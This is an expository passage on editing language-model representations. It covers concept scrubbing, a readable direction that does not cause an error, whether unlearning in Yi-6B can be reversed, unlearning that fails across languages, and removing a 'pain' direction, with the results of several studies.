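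Later layers can also rebuild a concept from other information in the text. To prevent this, an editor can apply LEACE at every layer, but fitting all the edits on the original model may fail because each edit changes the activations that the next layer receives. *Concept scrubbing* instead edits the layers in order, fitting each edit on the activations produced after the earlier edits have been applied.

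Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. Scrubbing with SAL, an older method that ignores correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. A researcher who used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

### A readable direction may not be a cause

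A direction doesn't necessarily cause a behaviour just because a probe can read the relevant information from it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that removing such a direction made an error worse in one case. They gave models unfinished sentences that name one person once and another twice. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John then hands a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, Pythia-160M usually preferred the repeated name. At its lowest point, it gave the correct name the higher score in only 31.7% of these choices.

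A linear decoder can use a direction in the activation at the second "John" to tell whether the name is a repeat. Dahiya and Blondin found that subtracting this direction, a seemingly natural target for fixing the error, lowered accuracy instead. Accuracy fell steadily from 31.7% to 23.0% as they subtracted larger multiples. Random directions, and a direction from a decoder trained on shuffled labels, had little effect.

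The more likely cause was a set of 21 heads in the attention modules. Replacing each head's output with its average on sentences without a repeated name shifted the model's preference toward the correct answer. Another test changed only the information that these heads read at the first "John", substituting the other name. The heads then supported the substituted name, which is strong evidence that they were copying whatever name they found there. The direction for repetition did not drive the error, even though it was readable.

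### Hidden or gone?

Fine-tuning an edited model can reveal knowledge that earlier tests missed, as it did in the relearning tests of CIR and RepSelect. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in a model's activations that would distinguish reversible from irreversible forgetting. They compared the first principal component at each layer before and after unlearning. They also measured how far the activations moved in the plane of the original model's top two components, averaged over layers (the *mean PCA distance*). Their other measures were centred kernel alignment, which scores the similarity of two sets of activations from 0 to 1, and Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight.

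The table shows the results of using gradient ascent to carry out 100 unlearning requests in succession on Yi-6B, a language model. The model was then retrained on the forget set, the data it was meant to unlearn. Before unlearning, its accuracy on this set was 78.9%.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | PCA distance after unlearning | PCA distance after relearning |
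|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Accuracy after unlearning was very low at the two higher rates, but the unlearning was reversible only at the lower of the two. The PCA distance distinguished these cases before any relearning. However, in the irreversible case, accuracy on the retain set was also only 1.8% after relearning, compared with 65.5% originally, so the large distance reflects a ruined model rather than successful erasure.

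The PCA distance may also miss a more selective edit, because it tracks only two components, and in many models the first mainly reflects a few tokens with massive activations. A method such as RepSelect, which acts mostly along lower components, could remove knowledge without moving the activations much along those two. A small PCA distance is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is still there.

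Xu and colleagues describe one case of unlearning as seemingly irreversible without being catastrophic. They restricted unlearning to influential weights, which lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 51.4% on the retain set. Fine-tuning on unrelated text then raised forget accuracy only to 31.5%. However, this relearning test was an easy one to pass, and the 14-point loss on the retain set is substantial. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

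Knowledge can also remain accessible through another language, without any fine-tuning. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* used UNLEARN, which subtracts a task matrix from the weights, to unlearn facts about TOFU's fictional authors. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed TOFU's forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but failed it in Hindi's own script. After unlearning in Hindi, the model passed in Hindi, but the forgetting did not carry over consistently to the other languages.

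Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, since bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi questions and answers. The test compares the edited model with one that never saw the facts. A pass means only that there was no clear difference between them, so even a pass in one language is limited evidence of forgetting.

The weights partly explain this. The task matrices for different languages overlap heavily, but each also has a language-specific part. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in all the languages, while removing a language-specific part mainly affected that language. An edit fitted in one language can therefore leave intact directions that another language uses. However, the models had learned these facts by fine-tuning, and knowledge from a model's original training may be organised differently.

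### When removal seems to do nothing

An edit can also seem to have no effect because the test never elicited the behaviour it would change. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction in 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain from similar text without pain. They projected it out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, then gave the models conversations in which a user insults or dismisses them. The replies were essentially unchanged in 24 of the 25 models.

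Removing the direction did not change these particular replies, but the unedited models had mostly agreed with the user or said that AI has no human feelings, so there was little distress for the edit to remove. The direction can still affect behaviour, since all 25 models began to write about worthlessness and failure when Tagliabue and colleagues added it to activations on neutral prompts.

Some of the other edits had not fully removed the direction. One run-time version reduced the activations' component along the direction by only about 40%, whereas editing the weights reduced that component to zero at every layer. Before interpreting a null result, an editor should therefore confirm that the edit removed the direction and that the unedited model shows the behaviour on the same prompts.
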